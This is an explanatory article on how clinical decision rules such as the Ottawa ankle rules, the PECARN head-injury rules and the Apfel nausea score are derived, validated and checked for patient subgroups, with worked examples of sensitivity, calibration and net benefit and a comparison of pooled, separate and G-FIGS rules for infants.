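# What the validation of clinical decision rules teaches about auditing AI for each patient subgroup

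## What is a clinical decision rule, and how is one made?

A clinical decision rule is a short, explicit set of findings that sorts patients by risk or indicates what to do next. Doctors use such rules to decide who needs a scan, a blood test or a hospital bed. With the Ottawa ankle rules, for example, an emergency doctor presses on a few points of bone, asks the patient to take some steps, and decides from that whether the ankle needs an X-ray. Researchers have written standards for making these rules since 1985, and they have had many failures to learn from. An AI system that estimates a patient's risk does a similar job with many more inputs, and doctors will want to know many of the same things about it.

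*Methodologic Standards for the Development of Clinical Decision Rules in Emergency Medicine* (Stiell and Wells, 1999) defines a clinical decision rule as a tool that is derived from original research, rather than a committee's consensus, and combines three or more findings from the patient's history, the physical examination or simple tests. The terminology is inconsistent. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) lists twelve terms that researchers use interchangeably with "clinical prediction rule", including "risk score", "prognostic model" and "clinical decision rule".

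A prediction model is a formula or program that outputs a probability, such as a 12% chance of a fracture, and leaves the doctor to decide what to do. A decision rule directs an action, such as X-raying an ankle or sending a patient home. Adding a threshold for action, such as "X-ray everyone above 5%", turns a model into a rule. Doctors may not follow either, but Cowley and colleagues note that a directive is more likely to change what they do, while a probability alone leaves more room for their own judgement.

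### Deriving a rule

Derivation means choosing the findings and weights of a rule from data on patients with known outcomes. It should start from a decision that doctors find hard or make wastefully. Whether to X-ray an injured ankle was one such decision. Stiell (1991), in *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the emergency department use*, first looked at how two large university hospitals used X-rays for ankle injuries, and confirmed that doctors X-rayed most patients, although relatively few X-rays showed a fracture. Most of the doctors who ordered these X-rays thought a fracture highly unlikely.

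Many researchers skip this step. In *Why do authors derive new cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*, Ban, Wallace and colleagues (2017) reviewed 85 studies that derived new rules for heart and circulatory disease. In 33 of them, the introduction cited no existing rule. Of the 54 authors who answered a survey, only 25 said they had known of an existing rule at the time.

Researchers next enrol patients who should resemble those on whom doctors will later use the rule, so they try to include every consecutive patient who arrives with the complaint. If doctors enrol only the cases that worry them, the study's patients will be sicker than those who usually arrive. For its derivation study, reported in *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992), Stiell's team ran a pilot with 155 adults and then enrolled 750 adults with acute blunt ankle injuries at the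 emergency departments of two university hospitals. According to Core EM, a teaching site for emergency medicine, the team excluded children, pregnant women and anyone injured more than ten days earlier. The study therefore provided no evidence about those patients, and it left the question of whether children need their own rule to later work.

Even careful enrolment can miss patients. In *Risk stratification for significant acute traumatic intracranial hemorrhage in older adults*, Dubucs, Even and colleagues (2026) used much the same method to decide which older people need a head scan after a fall. Emergency doctors in France, Monaco and Slovakia assessed consecutive patients aged 65 or over, and the final study included 1,620. But it included only patients whose doctor had ordered a scan, and the team's earlier work suggested that about a quarter of older patients seen after a fall never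 get one. Dubucs and colleagues acknowledge the possible selection bias.

Doctors must write down the findings before anyone knows the outcome. A doctor who has already seen a fracture on the film will probably press harder on that spot and find it tender. In Ottawa, staff physicians recorded 32 standardized findings on a data sheet before the X-ray, and a radiologist read the films without seeing the sheets. The outcome also needs a fixed definition. The Ottawa team counted only "significant" fractures, which left out bone chips of 3 mm or less, because the two hospitals did not normally put those in plaster. All the figures for the rule's accuracy are based on that definition.

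Two doctors who examine the same ankle also have to find the same thing, or the patient's treatment will depend on who is on shift. Researchers measure this with kappa, the agreement between examiners beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two doctors agree on 80 ankles in 100, and would have agreed on 50 by chance, kappa is 0.6. The Ottawa team kept only findings with a kappa of about 0.6 or higher, and Dubucs and colleagues used the same threshold. A rule built from such findings can still fall below that threshold. In *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993), Stiell's team had doctors apply the finished rules to 116 patients, and kappa was 0.69 for the foot rule but only 0.56 for the ankle rule.

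That leaves the choice of predictors. The Ottawa team checked each finding's association with fracture one at a time, then used two methods that look at findings together. Logistic regression gives each finding a weight that allows for the others. Recursive partitioning splits the patients on one finding, splits the resulting groups on another, and carries on until some group contains no fractures at all. Read as a series of splits, the ankle rule of 1992 goes like this:

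1. Take everyone with pain near the malleoli, the bony knobs on either side of the ankle.
2. Pull out anyone who feels pain when the doctor presses the back edge or tip of either knob.
3. From the rest, pull out anyone who could not bear weight both right after the injury and in the emergency department.
4. From the rest, pull out anyone aged 55 or over.

All 70 significant ankle fractures were among the patients pulled out. (The team refined the rules a year later, and the version doctors use today has no age criterion.)

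When this kind of search has many candidate findings and few fractures, some combination can fit the data by luck and then do worse on new patients, which statisticians call overfitting. The usual rule of thumb is at least ten outcome events per candidate predictor, although simulation studies have reached different conclusions about whether ten is the right number. The Ottawa team had 70 ankle fractures and 32 candidate findings, or about two fractures per candidate, before the agreement check shortened the list. The study also did two things that Cowley and colleagues advise against. It screened findings one at a time for statistical significance, and it split age, a continuous measure, into two categories, which discards information. A doctor in a busy department may still prefer a cutoff of "55 or over" to a curve relating age to risk.

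Researchers can estimate the effect of overfitting without recruiting new patients. In bootstrapping, they draw several hundred random samples from the derivation patients, with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They rebuild the model in each sample, test each version on the original patients, and average the loss in performance. Dubucs and colleagues drew 500 such samples. Bootstrapping accounts for chance differences in which patients were included, but it cannot show how the rule would perform in a different kind of patient. That requires external validation, which tests the finished rule, unchanged, on people whose data were not used to make it.

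### Measuring accuracy and choosing a threshold

Suppose a hundred patients have sore wrists, and ten of them have a fracture. Two models sort the patients into the same three groups but differ in the risks they assign to the groups.

| Group | Patients | With fracture | Without fracture | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 1 | 49 | 2% | 1% |
| Middle | 30 | 3 | 27 | 10% | 3% |
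| High | 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% | 10% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 90 | | |

Suppose a hospital turns model A into a rule by X-raying everyone with a risk of 5% or more. The rule flags the middle and high groups and clears the low group.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the outcome whom the rule flags: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the outcome whom the rule clears: 49 of 90, or 54%.
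- **Negative predictive value** is the share of cleared patients who in fact do not have the outcome: 49 of 50, or 98%.

The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because ninety of the hundred have no fracture. A rule that cleared everybody would have a negative predictive value of 90% and a sensitivity of zero. For a given sensitivity and specificity, the negative predictive value rises as the condition gets rarer.

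Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above patients without it, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is the c-statistic, also known as the AUC. Pairing each of the ten fracture patients with each of the ninety others makes 900 pairs. The fracture patient has the higher predicted risk in 603 pairs, and the two risks are equal in 214, each of which counts as half. The c-statistic is therefore (603 + 107) / 900, or 0.79. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

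Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. Model A is perfectly calibrated here. For example, it gives the middle group a 10% risk, and 3 of those 30 patients have a fracture. Model B's predicted risks are too low for every group. It puts the groups in the same order, so its c-statistic is also 0.79, and the models look equally good by that measure alone. But at the same 5% threshold, model B flags only the high group and misses four in ten fractures. Once researchers notice this kind of error, they can often correct it by adjusting the predicted risks without changing the ranking.

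Where the threshold belongs depends on what a mistake costs. A lower threshold catches more fractures and sends more healthy people for films. A hospital that X-rays at a risk of 5% is in effect accepting 19 unneeded films to find one fracture, because 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Decision curve analysis puts that exchange rate into a single figure, the net benefit. With a threshold risk of t,

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

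At a 5% threshold, model A flags 9 patients with fractures and 41 without, so its net benefit is (9 − 41/19) / 100, or about 0.068. X-raying everyone gives (10 − 90/19) / 100, or about 0.053. Model B's net benefit is also 0.053, so at this threshold using it is no better than X-raying everyone.

The Ottawa team aimed for 100% sensitivity, accepted whatever specificity came with that, and then picked the version with the fewest findings. It did not specify how many unneeded films were worth taking to avoid one missed fracture. An unneeded ankle film means some expense, some waiting and a little radiation, while a missed fracture can hurt the patient and lead to a lawsuit against the doctor. Stiell and Wells mention emergency physicians' worry about the legal consequences of a missed diagnosis as a barrier to the use of rules generally. Doctors would probably not have used a rule that missed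 the occasional fracture, however many films it saved.

The trade-off was low specificity, at 40.1%. Of the 689 patients who had ankle films, 619 had no significant fracture. The rule would have spared about 248 of them an X-ray, which gives the study's estimate of 36% fewer ankle films. The other 371 or so would have had an X-ray they turned out not to need. A companion rule for the middle of the foot identified all 32 significant fractures on 230 foot films.

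Perfect sensitivity in a derivation study still deserves some suspicion. The team built the rule to catch those 70 fractures, and 70 is not many. Dubucs and colleagues also derived two rules that caught all 72 significant bleeds, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 95% to 100%, so the result is compatible with a rule that misses one bleed in twenty.

### A model in points: nausea after surgery

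The ankle rule has no arithmetic in it. Many other tools start as a formula that someone later simplifies into points, and a common one predicts nausea and vomiting in the day after an operation. Apfel, Läärä and colleagues (1999), in *A Simplified Risk Score for Predicting Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting*, pooled 520 adults from Oulu in Finland with 520 from Würzburg in Germany, all of whom had anaesthesia with inhaled gases and no preventive drugs against nausea. Logistic regression gave weights for four risk factors:

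risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−S))

S = −2.28 + 1.27 (female) + 0.65 (earlier motion sickness or nausea after surgery) + 0.72 (non-smoker) + 0.78 (opioid painkillers after the operation)

Each factor counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A patient with none of them has S = −2.28 and a risk of about 9%. A patient with all four has S = 1.14 and a risk of about 76%. None of the factors has to cause nausea for the rule to work, so the lower predicted risk for smokers is not a reason to take up smoking before an operation.

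The minus sign in front of 2.28 is easy to lose in copying. Without it, the formula gives a patient with no risk factors a 91% risk, an error an anaesthetist would spot at once. Apfel and colleagues also report the baseline odds as 0.10, which is possible only if the number is negative. Because the formula is visible, a reader with a calculator and some clinical sense can catch the mistake.

For use on the ward, Apfel and colleagues dropped the weights and counted the factors. Patients with none, one, two, three or four of them had risks of 10%, 21%, 39%, 61% and 79%. The c-statistic barely fell, but the simplification can change an individual patient's estimated risk. A non-smoking woman with neither of the other factors scores two points, and so does a man who smokes, gets seasick and will need opioids. The points give both of them a risk of 39%, while the weighted formula gives 43% for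 the woman and 30% for the man.

The formula also leaves out a fifth term from the original regression, which added 0.76 for men with a history of motion sickness or nausea after surgery. Restoring this term raises the man's risk from 30% to 48%, above the woman's. Apfel and colleagues dropped it from the final score because it made no significant difference to the c-statistic. The estimate was imprecise (an odds ratio of 2.14, with an interval from 1.16 to 3.97), so dropping it may have been sensible. Still, a term can matter a good deal for one group of patients while barely changing a measure that averages over all patients.

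Up to this point the score is a prediction model. Apfel and colleagues then turned it into a decision rule by adding a threshold: they suggested that doctors consider preventive treatment for anyone with at least two factors. *Advances in the prevention and management of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, a narrative review, reports that the score is the most commonly used tool of its kind, with sensitivity and specificity of around 65–70%. Those figures would be too low for a fracture rule, but doctors have evidently found them good enough for nausea, where a wrong guess means an unneeded drug or an unpleasant night.

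### Five levels of evidence

A newly derived rule is a hypothesis. Cowley and colleagues, adapting a scheme by Reilly and Evans, describe five levels of evidence for a rule and what a clinician may justifiably do with it at each level.

| Level | What researchers have done | What a clinician may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Derivation | Built the rule from patients with known outcomes | Wait; the rule is not ready for patient care |
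| 2. Narrow validation | Tested it on new patients in one setting | Use it cautiously in patients like those in the derivation study |
| 3. Broad validation | Tested it in varied settings, with a wide range of patients and clinicians | Trust its predictions |
| 4. Narrow impact analysis | Shown in one setting that using it improves decisions | Let it inform decisions, cautiously, in similar settings |
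| 5. Broad impact analysis | Shown the same in varied settings | Use it in varied settings, expecting patients to benefit |

Up to level 3, the evidence concerns a rule's predictions. The big step is to level 4, which requires an impact analysis, a study of whether using the rule changes decisions and improves care. A rule can predict well and still fail to improve care because doctors forget it, misapply it or overrule it. The Ottawa ankle rules reached the impact analysis stage, with a validation study in 1993 and later a trial across several hospitals, *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*.

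Few rules are broadly validated or have their impact analysed. Cowley and colleagues cite a review of 101 rules for children, of which 17% had undergone narrow validation, 8% had undergone broad validation, and none had an impact analysis. Among 434 rules for primary care, 12 had an impact analysis.

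## When do different patients need different rules?

The Ottawa ankle study left open whether children need their own rule. A much larger study of head injuries in children produced two rules, one for children under two and one for older children.

### Two rules for head injuries

A CT scan can show whether an injured child's brain is bleeding, but the radiation slightly raises the child's risk of cancer. *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries* (Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues, 2009) looked for children who could safely go without a scan. Doctors call the resulting rules PECARN, after the research network that developed them, the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network. The study enrolled patients under 18 who came to one of 25 North American emergency departments within 24 hours of a head injury and scored 14 or 15 on the Glasgow Coma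 Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 to 15.

Of the 42,412 children in the analysis, 376 (0.9%) had a clinically important brain injury. The team defined this as an injury that led to death, brain surgery, more than 24 hours on a breathing tube, or at least two nights in hospital. Like the definition of a "significant" fracture in Ottawa, this definition leaves out injuries that nobody would treat. It also let the team classify the nearly two thirds of children who never had a scan.

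The team derived one rule for children younger than two and another for children two and older. A child with none of the findings in the column for their age group is at very low risk and can normally go without a scan.

| | Under two | Two and over |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Coma score below 15, or other signs of an altered mental state | The same |
| Loss of consciousness | 5 seconds or more | Any |
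| Skull | A fracture the doctor can feel | Signs of a fracture at the base of the skull |
| Cause of injury | Severe, such as a fall of more than 3 feet | Severe, such as a fall of more than 5 feet |
| Other signs | A swelling on the scalp, except on the forehead | Vomiting |
| Reported by parent or child | Not acting normally, according to the parent | Severe headache |

*Derivation and Validation of a Simplified Clinical Prediction Rule for Identifying Children* (Rowe, Wiesendanger and colleagues, 2020) lists the fall heights, along with causes that count as severe at any age, such as a crash that throws the child from the car.

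The clearest reason for having two rules is in the last row of the table. A baby cannot report a headache, so the doctor has to ask the parents how the child is behaving. Some of the other rows use the same finding in both rules, but with a different cutoff. *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* compares the three highest-quality rules for children's head injuries, and only PECARN's has separate versions by age.

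Infants had about the same overall risk as older children. Among the children whom the team set aside for testing the rules, 25 of 2,216 under two had an important injury (1.1%), against 63 of 6,411 older ones (1.0%). Even if the risks had differed greatly, a single rule with an added term for age could have accounted for the difference. Separate rules make sense when doctors have to look for different findings in each group, or when the same finding points to a different risk.

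Mistakes can also do more harm in one group than in another. *Pediatric Head Injury*, a summary for clinicians, puts the risk of a fatal cancer from one head CT at up to 1 in 1,500 for a one-year-old and 1 in 5,000 for a ten-year-old. If cancer were the only harm from a scan, a doctor who would accept 100 unneeded scans to find one injury in ten-year-olds should accept only 30 in one-year-olds. That would justify a different threshold for each age, even if one model predicted risk equally well at both.

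In the children set aside for testing, the infants' rule caught all 25 important injuries and the older children's rule caught 61 of 63. Neither rule missed a child who needed surgery. Although the study was very large, the infants' rule was tested on only 25 important injuries, so the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from 86% to 100%.

A fixed age cutoff also treats nearly identical patients differently. A toddler's four-foot fall counts as severe the day before her second birthday but not the day after. Children under two also differ from one another, and Abid, Kuppermann and colleagues (2021) note that nobody had specifically evaluated such rules in infants younger than three months.

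### What each option costs a small group

Suppose a study of head injuries has 12 candidate findings and 300 injured children, of whom 30 are infants. If the researchers wrote one rule for all the children, they would have 25 injuries per candidate finding, well above the usual minimum of ten. But nine in ten of those injuries happened to older children, who would largely determine which findings make it into the rule. A finding that matters only in infants might be left out.

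Something like this happened when Rowe and colleagues, including Kuppermann, reanalysed the PECARN data with four machine learning methods without dividing the children by age. They dropped the parents' report of the child's behaviour because too many answers were missing, which removed one of the six findings in the infants' rule. They concluded that none of the four models did better than predicting that no child had an injury.

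That comparison is weak, though. Among children with a full coma score and no sign of a skull fracture, all four models cleared all 13,557 test patients, including the 65 with important injuries. A model can rank patients well and still clear everyone if its threshold is too high for a rare outcome. Rowe and colleagues were left with a simple rule that treats every child with a full coma score and no sign of a skull fracture as low-risk. By their figures, it would clear 192 children with important injuries, more than half of all children with such injuries and coma scores of 14 or 15.

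Another option is to keep one rule but add an interaction term, which gives a finding a different weight in one group. If x is a finding such as vomiting (1 if present, 0 if absent) and g is the age group (1 for infants, 0 for older children), the score becomes

S = a + b·x + c·g + d·x·g

The finding adds b to an older child's score and b + d to an infant's. Apfel and colleagues dropped a term like d, which applied only to some men, from their nausea score. A rule that doesn't add up points can also treat a finding differently in different patients. CHALICE, a British rule for children's head injuries, flags a coma score below 14 in most children but below 15 in babies under one, according to *A prospective observational study to assess the diagnostic accuracy*, the protocol for the Australasian study.

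The estimate of d depends on the 30 injured infants, however many older children the study has. If the researchers add an interaction for every finding, ordinary logistic regression gives exactly the same predictions as two separate models. It is safer to add only one or two interactions that they had a medical reason to expect.

If the researchers derive separate rules, they have only 30 injuries with which to test the infants' 12 candidate findings, or 2.5 injuries per finding. The infants' rule will probably overfit, and even if it is good, the researchers will struggle to show it. PECARN could split its data because it had enrolled more than 10,000 children under two.

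Researchers can also leave a group out of a rule. The Canadian CT head rule, for minor head injuries, excludes anyone under 16 and anyone who takes the blood thinner warfarin. Researchers then avoid making estimates from a handful of cases, but doctors get no help deciding whether to scan those patients. The same rule recommends a scan for everyone aged 65 or over, which avoids missed injuries in that group but doesn't identify who could go without a scan. Dubucs and colleagues have since derived rules for these older patients.

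### Sharing some of the data

Researchers can also write a separate rule for each group while giving some weight to patients from the other group. Nasseri, Singh and colleagues (2022) do this with G-FIGS, a method they describe in *Group Probability-Weighted Tree Sums for Interpretable Modeling of Heterogeneous Data*. They divided children at age two and tested the method on three PECARN datasets, covering injuries to the brain (376 cases among 42,428 children), the neck (540 among 3,313) and the abdomen (203 among 12,044).

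The first step is to estimate how typical each child is of an age group. A model uses the child's findings, but not the child's age, to estimate the probability that the child is under two. Headache, memory loss and bicycle accidents point to an older child. A missing entry for headache is also a clue, since a baby can't report one. In the brain injury data, that entry is missing for about a third of the children.

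That probability becomes the child's weight. Say a three-year-old has fallen off a sofa and has no findings that depend on speech. If the model gives a 40% chance that this child is under two, the child counts as 0.4 of a patient in the infants' rule and 0.6 in the older children's rule. A ten-year-old who fell off a bicycle and cannot remember it might count as 0.01 of a patient in the infants' rule. Infants get weights too, so an infant with unusual findings counts as less than one patient in the infants' rule.

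The model that estimates age group should not separate the groups too well. Nasseri and colleagues tried random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found that they distinguished the age groups so sharply that the groups shared little data. When the weights are close to 0 and 1, the method is nearly the same as fitting a separate rule for each group.

Using these weights also means assuming that children with similar records have similar risks. If vomiting indicates a different risk in a baby than in a three-year-old, using data from three-year-olds can make the infants' rule worse.

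The next step is to grow the rules with FIGS, an algorithm described in *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022). An ordinary decision tree is a series of questions, like the ankle rule, and it repeats questions unnecessarily when findings add to the risk independently. Suppose that finding A adds one point of risk, and that B and C together add another. A single tree needs a question about A, then questions about B and C on both branches, for a total of five. Two small trees whose results are added together need only three.

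FIGS builds such a sum one question at a time. At each step it calculates r, the difference between each patient's outcome (1 or 0) and the current prediction. It tries every possible question at the end of every existing branch, and also as the start of a new tree. It then keeps the question with the largest gain:

gain = Σ(r − r̄)² before the split − Σ(r − r̄)² among the yeses − Σ(r − r̄)² among the noes

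Here r̄ is the average of r in the group. G-FIGS also multiplies each patient's contribution by the weight from the first step. Because injured children are rare, each counts more than an uninjured child, by about 112 to 1 in the brain injury data. The algorithm stops at a preset number of questions, never more than 16 in this study, so that a doctor can read the result.

Reading the infants' rule for neck injuries shows that its second tree lowers the predicted risk of children who arrived by ambulance. Nasseri and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but report that adding the tree raises specificity by 8.7 points and lowers sensitivity by only 0.4 points.

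### Did sharing help?

Nasseri and colleagues derived each model on 60% of the children, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. They did this with ten random splits of the data and averaged the results. For each model, they measured the highest specificity it could reach while catching a given share of the injuries. All three methods below use FIGS to grow the trees, and the results below are for brain injuries.

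| Sensitivity of at least | One pooled rule | Separate rules | G-FIGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 23.8% | 39.9% | 42.0% |
| 94% | 18.2% | 19.7% | 23.0% |
| 96% | 12.1% | 17.5% | 14.7% |
| 98% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

G-FIGS did better than separate rules at three of the four levels and worse at 96%. But most of these figures have standard errors of 6.5 to 9 points, so chance could easily explain the differences between the two. Even the 18-point lead over the pooled rule at 92% is uncertain.

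Tan and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the first, broke the results down by age. These are the specificities at a sensitivity of at least 92% within each age group:

| | One pooled rule | Separate rules | G-FIGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, under two | 36.3% | 31.1% | 17.2% |
| Brain, two and over | 24.5% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| Neck, under two | 56.1% | 6.9% | 65.9% |
| Neck, two and over | 37.8% | 39.5% | 40.7% |
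| Abdomen, under two | 39.4% | 9.0% | 24.3% |
| Abdomen, two and over | 24.9% | 28.0% | 27.9% |

G-FIGS did well overall on brain injuries because of its results for older children. Infants were the smaller group and had the most to gain from sharing data across ages, yet they did worse with G-FIGS than with either separate rules or the plain pooled rule. For neck injuries, infants did much better with G-FIGS than with separate rules. For abdominal injuries, the plain pooled rule served them best. Separate rules did very badly for infants on both neck and abdominal injuries, as one would expect if the data included few such injuries to learn from.

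Tan and colleagues give no standard errors for this breakdown, and those for infants must be large. For neck injuries in infants, each method's specificity is the same at all four sensitivity levels. This suggests that a test set included no more than twelve injured infants, because missing one of twelve already brings sensitivity below 92%.

For brain injuries, separate rules have a specificity of 39.9% overall but only 31.1% and 25.3% in the two age groups. The two tables can differ this way because the overall figure only requires a rule to catch 92% of all injured children, not 92% in each age group. A rule can meet that overall target while missing a larger share of the injured infants.

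Neither paper includes the original PECARN rules in its comparisons, though a doctor would want to see them there. In the children whom Kuppermann and colleagues set aside for testing, the two rules together caught 86 of 88 important injuries and cleared 58% of the children without one. At a sensitivity of 96%, G-FIGS cleared about 15%. The comparison is a bit unfair to G-FIGS, because a small set of trees offers only a few thresholds, and in an unlucky split of the data the only one that catches enough injuries may flag almost every child. One G-FIGS model reached 97.1% sensitivity and 58.9% specificity on the data used to derive it, much like the PECARN rules. So the low averages probably reflect how much these models vary from one split to the next.

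Nasseri and colleagues wrote that their models need external validation before anyone uses them. Tan and colleagues repeated the warning in their longer paper and did not report an external validation. Judging by these two papers, the G-FIGS rules are still at the first of the five levels of evidence, and a hospital has no reason to replace the PECARN rules with them.

### Who is in the derivation data?

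None of these methods can do much for patients who are barely in the data. Two members of the G-FIGS team, Chandan Singh and Aaron Kornblith, later helped to examine which patients the data include. *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) analysed 690 rules and scores from MDCalc, a website where doctors look up such tools. The researchers found the full text of the original study for 652 of them. The median tool had five predictors, and the median derivation study had 853 patients.

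Participants were 73% White and 55% male. Of the 374 tools in the comparison by sex, 65% came from studies with more male than female patients. Another 25 tools came from studies of one sex only. Studying one sex is reasonable for a score that diagnoses testicular torsion, but those 25 also include the Hamilton scale for depression, which is used for both men and women.

Compared with the US population, the studies had too many White patients and too few Latino ones. But the US population is a rough comparison, since 31% of the studies' authors worked in Europe, and a mostly White sample may represent a European hospital's patients quite well. Obra and colleagues say they used US figures because worldwide data on race and ethnicity were hard to get. They add that comparing the studies with the world's population would make the imbalance look worse.

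The team also looked for predictors that might work differently across groups. Age was the most common predictor overall, used in about a third of the tools. Thirteen tools used race or ethnicity, which is itself disputed. About as many used abdominal pain, which a clinician may misjudge when rating it for the patient. Slightly fewer used family history, which depends on what earlier doctors learned about the patient's relatives.

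Collecting outcomes can also introduce bias. For 177 of the tools, about a quarter, researchers needed follow-up to establish the outcome, and for 70 of these they relied at least partly on phone calls or visits. People without a phone, a means of transport or a shared language are harder to reach. The study behind the Canadian CT head rule left out patients the investigators could not contact. Even if researchers enrol a representative group of patients, they can therefore lose some groups disproportionately before they derive the rule.

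This evidence shows where bias could enter a rule, not that the rule works badly for any group. Obra and colleagues worked from published descriptions and did not test any tool's accuracy in any group. A rule from a study of mostly men may work well for women if the clinical findings it uses mean the same in both. According to *Bias Risks in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, the version for the journal *npj Digital Medicine* has a more cautious title that refers to "potential for algorithmic bias".

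Many of these tools were derived from too little data to support a separate rule for a minority. A study of the median size, 853 patients, would have about 85 cases if the outcome were about as common as ankle fractures were in Ottawa, or one in ten. A group that made up a tenth of the patients would contribute eight or nine of those cases, which by the usual rule of thumb is too few for even one candidate predictor.

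## How is a rule tested on new patients, and how much does one test prove?

A rule nearly always looks good when tested on the patients it was built from. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients. Their models used four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten columns of random noise to predict death within 28 days. A model built on all the patients had a c-statistic of 0.815. When they built models on small samples and tested each one on the same patients, the c-statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

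So researchers test a rule on other patients. What a good result means depends on who those patients are.

### Kinds of validation

Internal validation estimates how well a rule would perform in the population it was derived from. Researchers can use bootstrapping or cross-validation, in which they divide the patients into, say, ten groups, develop the rule on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been used for testing. Many researchers instead set aside a random third of their patients for testing. Collins and colleagues advise against this for most studies, because it leaves too few patients for either developing or testing the rule, and because researchers who dislike the result can split the data again.

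External validation takes the finished rule to new data, and it comes in several kinds.

| Kind | Who the new patients are | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Patients from the same or a similar setting in another period | The same hospital five years later |
| Geographic | Patients from other hospitals, regions or countries | A Canadian rule tested in France |
| Domain | A different kind of patient or care | A rule for adults tested in children |

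Alpers and Westphal (2026) point out in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* that in machine learning, a "validation set" is usually the data used to tune a model, and the "test set" is the data used to measure its performance. A machine learning paper can therefore report good results on a validation set without having validated the model in the medical sense.

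Internal-external cross-validation falls between the two. It suits data from several hospitals or regions:

1. Leave out one region.
2. Build the model on all the others.
3. Test it on the region left out.
4. Repeat until each region has had its turn, then build the final model on everyone.

The developers of the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts which adults with COVID-19 will deteriorate, used this method on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. According to Collins and colleagues, the c-statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 across the regions. The method uses all the data and shows how much performance varies between places. But it can only compare places already in the data, so the ISARIC result is little evidence of how well the model would perform in Brazilian hospitals.

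### Checking the predicted risks

Calibration often worsens more than discrimination when a model is used in a new setting, and researchers commonly summarize calibration with two numbers. The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) divides the number of patients who had the outcome by the number the model predicted, found by adding up every patient's predicted risk. In the earlier example of a hundred sore wrists, model B's predicted risks add up to 3.4 fractures. There were actually ten fractures, so model B's O:E ratio is 2.9, while model A's is exactly 1.

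A ratio of 1 can still hide errors, because risks that are too high for some patients can cancel out risks that are too low for others. The calibration slope picks up one common pattern of this kind. Researchers fit the equation

log-odds of actual risk = α + β × log-odds of predicted risk

to the new patients, where the log-odds of a risk p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The slope is β, and ideally it is 1. If β is 0.5 and α is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% really have a risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% really have one of 25%. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and overfitting is the usual reason. A slope above 1 means they are too timid.

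### How new are the new patients?

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) argue in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* that external validation can test two different properties. A model is reproducible if it works on new patients from the same population, and transportable if it also works in a different but related population. They take this distinction from a 1999 paper by Justice, Covinsky and Berlin. A study described as an external validation may test only reproducibility, because its patients are practically the same as those used to develop the model.

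Debray and colleagues measure how much the patients used to test a model differ from those used to build it. They fit a second model that predicts, from a patient's findings and outcome, which of the two groups the patient was in. If its c-statistic is near 0.5, little better than chance, the groups are much alike. They tried this on a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, using one set of patients to build it and three others to test it.

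| | Derivation | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Hospital care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| With a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| How well the second model tells them from the derivation patients (c-statistic) | | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Clot model's c-statistic | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Clot model's calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
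| Predicted risks, on average | Correct | Too high | About right | Too low |

Test 1 tested reproducibility, and the other two tested transportability. The model discriminated better in the two unfamiliar groups than in the familiar one. Debray and colleagues had expected this, since patients in the unfamiliar groups varied more in risk, which makes them easier to rank. Surprisingly, the model overestimated risk in Test 1, even though those patients looked almost the same as the original ones. A predicted risk of 30% should have been about 20%.

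Similarity is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model will perform. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) describes another case, a German score that predicts whether the heart will restart after a cardiac arrest. Two European studies, where hearts restarted in 44% and 50% of patients, found poor calibration in some subgroups. A third study, where the figure was only 28%, reported good calibration, although one would have expected the score to fit that setting worse.

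### The 2024 test of the PECARN rules

In *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*, Holmes, Yen and colleagues (2024) report one of the largest external validations of any decision rule. They tested the two PECARN head injury rules and the one for blunt abdominal injuries at six emergency departments in California and Texas between 2016 and 2021. The abdominal rule clears a child who has none of seven findings: abdominal pain, abdominal tenderness, signs of injury on the abdominal wall, signs of injury on the chest wall, vomiting, weak breath sounds, or a coma score below 14. For this rule, the outcome was an abdominal injury that led to death or to treatment such as surgery or a blood transfusion.

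Doctors recorded the findings before they saw any scan, and ordered scans as they saw fit. *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children* (Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) set out the study's protocol before the results were in. Under the protocol, staff also phoned or texted the families of children sent home. If they couldn't reach a family, they searched the medical records for missed injuries.

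| Rule | Children enrolled | With the injury | Of these, flagged | Cleared by the rule | Of these, injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 7,542 | 145 | 145 | 3,488 | 0 |
| Head, under two | 5,647 | 42 | 42 | 2,940 | 0 |
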